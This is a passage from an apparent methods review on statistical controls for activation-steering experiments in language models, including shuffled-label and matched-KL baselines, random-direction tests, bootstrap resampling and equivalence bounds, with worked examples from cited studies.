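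But shuffling doesn't remove the concept completely. Write the activation difference for pair i as m + e_i, where m is the average difference and e_i is that pair's deviation from it. With a random sign g_i of +1 or −1 for each of N pairs, the shuffled average is

(1/N) Σ_i g_i (m + e_i) = (Σ_i g_i / N) m + (1/N) Σ_i g_i e_i

Random signs rarely cancel exactly, so some of m remains. It shrinks as N grows, but so does the second term, and rescaling the vector to its original length enlarges both. If the deviations have a typical length s and are roughly perpendicular to m, the cosine between the shuffled vector and m is about

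z / √(z² + s²/‖m‖²), where z = Σ_i g_i / √N

For large N, z is approximately standard normal, so using more pairs doesn't reduce the remaining cosine. If s is three times the length of m, the cosine is 0.32 when z is 1 and 0.55 when z is 2, far above the roughly 0.016 typical of an isotropic direction. Some shuffled vectors therefore have a large component along the real steering vector, in either the same or the opposite direction.

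This may explain why Raj's steering vectors beat the label-shuffled control least often. If so, failing to beat that control is not good evidence that a steering vector lacks the concept. Swapping the labels in exactly half of the pairs would give a cleaner control, because the signs would add up to zero and remove the m term.

Shuffling also destroys every other consistent difference between the two sets of answers. If the sycophantic answers are usually longer, the real vector contains a length difference that the shuffled ones mostly lack. A larger effect from the real vector then shows that some consistent difference matters, but not that the difference is sycophancy.

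### Vectors for other concepts

Another control is a vector for a different concept, built with the same procedure. Unlike a shuffled vector, it represents a real and consistent contrast. For example, adding a refusal vector tests whether any such contrast would raise sycophancy scores, perhaps because all vectors built from two-choice questions share a component related to the format. If the refusal vector changes sycophancy scores as much as the sycophancy vector does, the effect doesn't come from anything specific to sycophancy.

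Raj collected the measurements for such a comparison to study how behaviours affect one another. At seven depths in each of the four models, Raj steered with one behaviour's vector and measured the other six behaviours. Every vector was 20% as long as the average activation at its layer. The average absolute change was about 0.036 at 42% of the model's depth, and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths.

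Most of the layers chosen for steering in the Llama and Mistral models were near that 42% depth, so 0.036 is the more relevant figure. It is well below the average gain of 0.124 for the right vectors, but not negligible. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because 0.124 is an average of signed gains from settings chosen to work well, while 0.036 is an average of absolute values at a fixed length.

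The choice of the other concept affects how strict this control is. Vectors with a higher cosine tended to shift each other's behaviours in the same direction, although the rank correlation was only 0.290. A vector for a closely related behaviour may have an effect because the two behaviours overlap, so subtracting that effect would remove part of what the researcher wants to measure. A vector for a distant concept avoids this problem but may share too little with the original to be a strict test. Using several other concepts shows how much the result depends on this choice.

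The controls rule out different explanations, and none of them rules out all:

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | The vector's length alone | Greater sensitivity of the output to the vector's direction |
| Random, equal KL | General disruption of the same total size | Effects that any vector built from these activations would have |
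| Shuffled labels | Effects of the examples, format and procedure without the labels | Unintended differences that go with the labels |
| Another concept, same procedure | Effects shared by all contrasts built this way | Unintended differences found only in the target concept's examples |

### Matching entropy

An intervention can also make an answer more likely by making the model less confident. To test this, researchers match the control on the average change in entropy instead of KL:

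E[H(q_c) − H(p)] = E[H(q_int) − H(p)]

where q_c is the output distribution with the control at strength c and q_int is the one with the intervention. If the intervention still moves the chosen outcome further, the added uncertainty can't fully account for its effect.

Entropy is less dependable to match than KL because it can rise or fall. If an intervention swaps the probabilities of two tokens, entropy doesn't change, so a control with zero strength matches it. If an intervention makes the model more confident, a random vector that only flattens the output can't match its entropy at any strength. Entropy matching is therefore most useful when the intervention clearly raises entropy and the researcher suspects that the increase explains the result.

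Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of matching in a study of the default language of Llama 3 8B. They looked for internal features that are more active in Hindi than in English and make Hindi tokens more likely, and did the same for Spanish. They then edited each language's features to make the model use that language when a prompt doesn't specify one. Their main score for Hindi combined a language detector's output with the probability of Hindi tokens minus that of English tokens. The Hindi edit raised this score from 0.10 to 0.78.

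Editing the same number of random features raised the score only to 0.15, while the score was 0.32 with an entropy-matched control and 0.35 with a KL-matched control. If the starting score was also 0.10 in these comparisons, the matched controls reproduced about a third of the language edit's gain, and the random features reproduced 7%. The language edit still has a much larger effect, but the equal-number control alone would have made that effect look almost entirely specific.

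General disruption could raise the Hindi score without making the model more likely to write Hindi. Part of the score is the total probability of Hindi tokens minus that of English tokens. Suppose these probabilities start at 0.05 and 0.60, and a disruption halves both, moving the lost probability to symbols and other languages. The difference rises from −0.55 to −0.275, even though Hindi has become less likely.

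Saha and colleagues report the two matched results in an appendix. Their main results table includes the random-feature control but neither matched one, and it gives no confidence intervals. The main text describes part of the outcome as something the method "is expected to improve". The strength of the evidence from 0.32 and 0.35 depends on what the controls perturbed, how close the matches were and how many perturbations went into each average. Ferrara's result for Mistral shows that calibrating a control doesn't guarantee a match.

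### Comparing two interventions at equal strength

The same choice arises when researchers compare two real interventions, such as features from two sparse autoencoders. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, whose paper supplied the chain-rule split of KL, found that the results of such comparisons depend on how the researcher equalises the interventions' strength.

The order can reverse. For example, suppose a vector of length α changes the logit difference by αt and produces a KL of ½α²g, where t is the vector's effect on the target per unit length and g is the output's sensitivity to the vector's direction. Vector A has t = 3 and g = 4, and vector B has t = 2 and g = 1.

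| Rule | Length of A | Length of B | Change in logit difference, A | Change in logit difference, B | KL, A | KL, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal length | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Equal KL | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Equal target effect | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.011 |

Vector A has the larger effect at equal length, but B has the larger effect at equal KL and reaches the same target effect with less KL. For small changes, matching on KL and matching on target effect always rank the vectors in the same order, because both rankings depend only on t/√g, while the ranking at equal length depends on t alone. For large changes, even the first two rankings can disagree, because the logit difference and KL no longer follow these formulas.

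Interventions on sparse autoencoder features can also be matched by multiplying each feature's activation by the same factor. This equalises neither length nor KL, because features differ in how active they usually are and in how strongly the output responds to them. Anyone claiming that one autoencoder's features steer better than another's therefore needs to state which matching rule they used, and the claim is more convincing if it holds under several rules.

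For practical steering, researchers can instead match interventions on how much they reduce other abilities. Raj selected the strongest setting that kept the estimated loss on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. With the 3-point limit, the chosen settings still lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by an average of 10.24 points. The test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how poorly the model predicts it, rose by an average of 6.63%. Two interventions with the same loss on the matching benchmarks may therefore differ greatly in how much they degrade performance elsewhere.

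## How many random directions, prompts and positions are needed?

A single random direction, such as the one Jung and colleagues used, can have an unusually large or small effect by chance. Testing many random directions shows how much their effects vary and how often one of them matches the effect of the vector under test.

### Random directions as a reference distribution

Suppose a researcher measures the effects of a steering vector and of K random directions. If the steering vector were just another random draw, its effect would be equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places in the ranking. The one-sided p-value, the probability of ranking at least this high by chance, is therefore

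p = (1 + number of random directions with an effect at least as large) / (K + 1)

With K random directions, the p-value can't fall below 1/(K + 1), even if the steering vector has a larger effect than all of them. This minimum is 0.167 for 5 directions and 0.048 for 20, so 5 directions are too few to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

Testing many layers separately requires more random directions. With 30 layers and a threshold of 0.05 for each, a useless vector would pass in 1.5 layers on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.05/30, or 1/600. Each layer then needs at least 599 random directions, or 17,970 in total. If the claim is only that the vector works in some layer, the researcher can instead compare its best layer with the best layer of each random draw. This is a single test, so 19 draws per layer are enough.

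A researcher needs fewer draws if they assume a shape for the distribution. For a short random vector of length α, the change in a logit difference is approximately the dot product of the vector and the logit difference's gradient g. When the number of dimensions d is large, this product is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation α‖g‖/√d. Five draws then give a usable test at the 0.05 level, although the steering vector's effect must exceed the random mean by 2.3 sample standard deviations. The approximation is unreliable for long vectors, and it doesn't apply to KL, which has a skewed distribution.

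### What small numbers of draws have shown

An older experiment shows how misleading a single random baseline can be. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) studied BERT and RoBERTa models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. The right answer in their test sentences depended only on how the two swapped words were related and whether the context allowed a more general word to replace a more specific one. In one model with 79.8% accuracy, removing the directions that encoded either property changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Removing the directions that predicted the answer itself lowered this model's accuracy by only 1.6 points, but lowered another model's by 16.5.

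Removing a few random directions had no effect either, so these results don't rule out that the model uses the properties. Rozanova and colleagues suspected that the representation was redundant and that the method removed too little of it, so they instead kept only the directions that encoded a property. Accuracy rose quickly as they added directions for the word relation, and less distinctly for the context property.

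In this version, keeping as few as three random directions could match the full model's accuracy or fall far below it. A researcher who happened to draw three good directions would see that the property's directions did no better, and might wrongly conclude that the property was irrelevant. Rozanova and colleagues recommend comparing against several random selections of the same size.

More recent studies use more draws, but still few. In their experiments with reassigned answer letters, Gao and colleagues averaged the effects of five fixed random vectors and subtracted that average from the steering effect. This requires estimating only the mean, which takes fewer draws than estimating how extreme the steering vector is. Their 95% interval for the effect under the original letters, 4.59 to 4.67, includes uncertainty from the choice of test items but not from the choice of random vectors.

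The omitted uncertainty could be larger than the interval's half-width of 0.04. If the effects of single random vectors had a standard deviation of 0.3, the mean of five would have a standard error of 0.13, or about 0.07 after averaging over the four models. An error of that size wouldn't overturn the main result, because the old letters gained at least 1.95 more than the intended meaning under every reassignment.

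With the 20 vectors per control that Raj drew, the usual interpolation puts the 97.5th percentile about halfway between the two largest values. The probability that another random vector would exceed it is between 1/21 and 2/21 (4.8% to 9.5%) instead of the nominal 2.5%. This supports Raj's decision to treat the comparison as descriptive.

Even so, chance can't plausibly explain the overall pattern. If the steering vectors were no better than label-shuffled ones, they should have exceeded that percentile in about 5 to 10 of the 109 settings, but they did so in 79. Many of the settings share a model and a steering vector, so they aren't independent tests, and the strength of this evidence is hard to express as a single p-value.

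### Tokens from the same prompt

Measuring 30,000 positions doesn't give 30,000 independent results if they come from 100 prompts. Positions in the same prompt share a topic, a format and a typical level of entropy, and attention carries an intervention's effects from earlier positions to later ones. An intervention with an unusually large effect at one position is therefore likely to have a large effect at other positions in the same prompt.

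Let m be the number of positions per prompt and ρ the correlation between two positions in the same prompt. Compared with independent positions, the variance of the mean is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 300 positions per prompt and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is about 16. The 30,000 positions carry about as much information as 1,900 independent ones, and a standard error computed as if all positions were independent is about a quarter of the correct size. Doubling the length of each prompt raises the effective number to about 1,940, while doubling the number of prompts raises it to about 3,760.

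The bootstrap can account for this dependence. The researcher draws 100 prompts from the original 100 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, then recalculates the result using all the positions of each drawn prompt. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate 95% confidence interval. If the prompts are related to one another, the researcher should resample whole groups of related prompts. For example, Gao and colleagues had many test items for each combination of setting and behaviour, so they resampled all the items for a combination together.

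Random directions add another source of variation. If the effect of direction k on prompt i is the sum of an overall mean, a prompt effect, a direction effect and a remainder, the average over P prompts and K directions has a variance of

σ²_prompt/P + σ²_direction/K + σ²_rest/(PK)

Suppose the three standard deviations are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, and the researcher tests 5 directions on 1,000 prompts. The standard error is 0.045, almost all of it due to variation between directions. Resampling only the prompts would miss that variation and give 0.007. Testing 50 directions would lower the standard error to 0.016, but testing 10,000 prompts instead would leave it at 0.045.

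To account for variation across both prompts and directions, the researcher resamples the two separately in each bootstrap repetition and uses every combination of the resampled prompts and directions. With very few directions, the bootstrap underestimates the variance between them, by about a fifth when there are five.

### When a few positions dominate the mean

KL values are often very unequal, because an intervention can leave most predictions nearly unchanged but overturn a few confident ones. Suppose that over 100 positions a steering vector produces a KL of 0.01 nats at 99 positions and 8 at the remaining one. The mean is 0.09, and the single position contributes 89% of it. Compare this with a random control that produces 0.02 everywhere:

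| Summary of KL | Steering vector | Random control | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.02 | +0.07 |
| Median | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| 95th percentile | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Maximum | 8 | 0.02 | +7.98 |

The steering vector has more than four times the control's mean KL but only half its median. The mean is the right summary of the total change over a text, because per-token KLs add up. The median describes a typical position, but it can miss an intervention that acts strongly at 40% of positions. High quantiles can detect such an intervention, although even the 95th percentile misses an effect at one position in a hundred. Reporting the mean, the median, the 99th percentile and the top 1% of positions' share of the total would show most of these differences.

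The mean is also hard to estimate. If 1% of positions have a KL of 8 and the rest 0.01, 37% of random samples of 100 positions contain no large value. Each of these samples has a mean of 0.01 and a bootstrap interval of zero width, because resampling can't produce values that aren't in the sample. But a sample of 100 with no large value is compatible with a true share of up to 3%, and so a mean of about 0.25. Estimating the true mean with a relative standard error of 10% would take about 7,800 independent positions.

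A paired difference subtracts the control's KL from the steering vector's at the same position. Some positions are sensitive to any disturbance, which raises both KLs, and pairing removes this shared variation. If the two KLs have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, a paired comparison needs a fifth as many positions for the same precision as one with separate samples for the steering vector and the control.

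Pairing doesn't solve the problem of extreme values. In the example, a paired t-test of whether the steering vector's mean KL is larger gives a p-value of 0.19, because the one large value raises the standard error along with the mean. A sign test would show that the control usually has the larger KL, as it does at 99 of the 100 positions. These results are compatible because the t-test compares means, while the sign test compares how often each KL is larger. The researcher should choose between the tests before seeing the data.

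### Paired baselines in prompt experiments

Researchers who edit prompts instead of activations must also separate an edit's specific effect from the model's general sensitivity to changes in its input. To test a model for bias, they might change a patient's gender in a medical question and count how often the answer changes. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) compared such edits with paraphrases that changed a similar share of the tokens. On 919 questions, swapping the gender changed 14.9% of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers and paraphrasing changed 14.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, and the difference was significant.

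Most of the effects that Yang and colleagues re-examined did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. They ran 120 tests on two Llama 3.1 models using MedPerturb, a dataset for testing whether gender and writing style affect medical advice. Only five results remained significant after a Bonferroni correction within each group of 12 tests. All five concerned the smaller model's response to exaggerated language, such as added exclamations. Some paraphrases of those texts changed fewer tokens than the exaggerated versions did, which could have inflated the difference.

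When Yang and colleagues compared the edits with a weaker baseline, the variation from sampling the same prompt repeatedly, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model were significant. Twelve of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline on any measure. The two comparisons used different statistics, so the change of baseline may not explain the whole reduction.

They used regression where they expected an effect in a particular direction. In one experiment, two Qwen3 models read 4,472 biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a nurse. The regression was

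Δ_i = β d_i + ε_i

where Δ_i is the log-odds of "professor" after the gender swap minus the log-odds after a paraphrase, and ε_i is the remaining variation. The variable d_i is +1 when the swap makes the person female and −1 when it makes the person male. Since the sample had equal numbers of both, a disturbance that shifts all the answers the same way cancels out of β. The estimates were −0.52 for the 8-billion-parameter model and −0.49 for the 32-billion one, so making the person female lowered the odds of "professor" by about 40%.

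This gender effect exceeded the baseline on every measure, but its size depended on the measure. In the larger model, the swap changed answers at a rate only 0.7 percentage points higher than the paraphrase did. The models' log-odds had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20, so a shift of half a unit rarely reversed an answer. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the excess in changed answers was no longer significant for the 8-billion-parameter model (p = 0.093), but the effect was still detectable with KL, JS divergence and the regression.

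The same regression showed almost no racial bias in decisions about pain treatment. Only one of 12 tests was significant, and it was for GPT-2 Large with a baseline that added an irrelevant sentence. The effect was no longer significant when the baseline was a paraphrase of matched size (p = 0.427).

These experiments perturb prompts, so their counts don't predict how many steering effects would remain after comparison with a control. The paired design also applies to steering, and so does the warning that counting changed answers can miss a consistent shift. To run the equivalent regression for steering, the researcher adds a vector in one condition, subtracts the same vector in the other, and codes the conditions as +1 and −1. Matching prompt changes by the share of tokens changed is closer to matching steering vectors by length than by effect.

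### Bounding a small effect

A non-significant difference isn't evidence that there is no effect. Suppose a steering vector exceeds its control by 0.10 with a standard error of 0.10. The 95% interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.30, so the data are compatible with no effect and with one three times the estimate. In another dataset that Yang and colleagues re-examined, stating that a person was Black raised a model's log-odds of a favourable decision by 1.00, but with only 70 scenarios the effect was not significantly larger than that of a paraphrase. They call such results indistinguishable from the baseline and do not claim that the effect is absent.

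An equivalence test can support a claim that an effect is negligible. The researcher chooses a margin δ, the smallest effect that would matter, and runs two one-sided tests. One tries to reject an effect of δ or more, and the other an effect of −δ or less. If both succeed at the 0.05 level, the effect lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and δ. If the true effect is zero, an 80% chance of success requires about

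n = 8.6 σ²/δ²

independent prompts, where σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. For σ = 0.2 and δ = 0.02, that is about 860.

Ferrara used this method in the study of whether models can report changes to their own activations. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered run scores higher for reporting a change than a randomly chosen unaltered run, with ties counting one half. Over 11,216 pairs of runs from two models, the AUROC was about 0.5007, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Ferrara calculated which margins the data could support instead of choosing one in advance. The tests supported an advantage over guessing of less than 0.15 percentage points (p < 0.0001) and less than 0.11 points (p < 0.05), but could not exclude an advantage of 0.10 points (p = 0.081).

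In the same data, another measure of discrimination, d′, was significantly above zero, at 0.0039 (95% interval 0.0017 to 0.0062). With this many runs, an effect can be statistically significant and still be far too small to use.

An equivalence bound covers only random error. Ferrara dropped pairs in which a model's answer was unreadable, and counting those answers as reporting no change moved d′ from 0.0039 to −0.1217. The narrow bound therefore depends on how the study handled unreadable answers, and it applies only to the models and interventions tested.

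### Choosing the layer and strength

If a researcher tries 30 layers and reports the effect of the best one on the same prompts used to choose it, the result is biased upward. If the vector has no effect in any layer and the estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.02, the best of the 30 will show a gain of about 0.04 on average. The usual remedy is to build the vector on one set of data, choose the layer and strength on another, and measure the effect on a third. Related prompts have to stay in the same set, or the test data won't be new. Gao and colleagues assigned every item about a given setting and behaviour to the same set for this reason.

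Raj's results show that this bias can be small for one outcome and large for another. The average behavioural gain on new questions (0.124) was almost the same as on the validation questions (0.125). Settings met the limits on lost benchmark accuracy less reliably on new questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 also met the accuracy limit. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 met both conditions. Raj cautions that some failures at the 1-point limit may reflect wide confidence intervals instead of real losses, because a setting passed only if the lower end of its interval stayed within the limit.

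Selection can also narrow the population that a result describes. When Gao and colleagues repeated their experiment with a method that steers individual attention heads, they used a rule set in advance to keep only models in which the method worked on validation data. This rule excluded Llama. The old letters again gained more than the intended meaning in all three remaining models, but this result describes only models that the method can steer.
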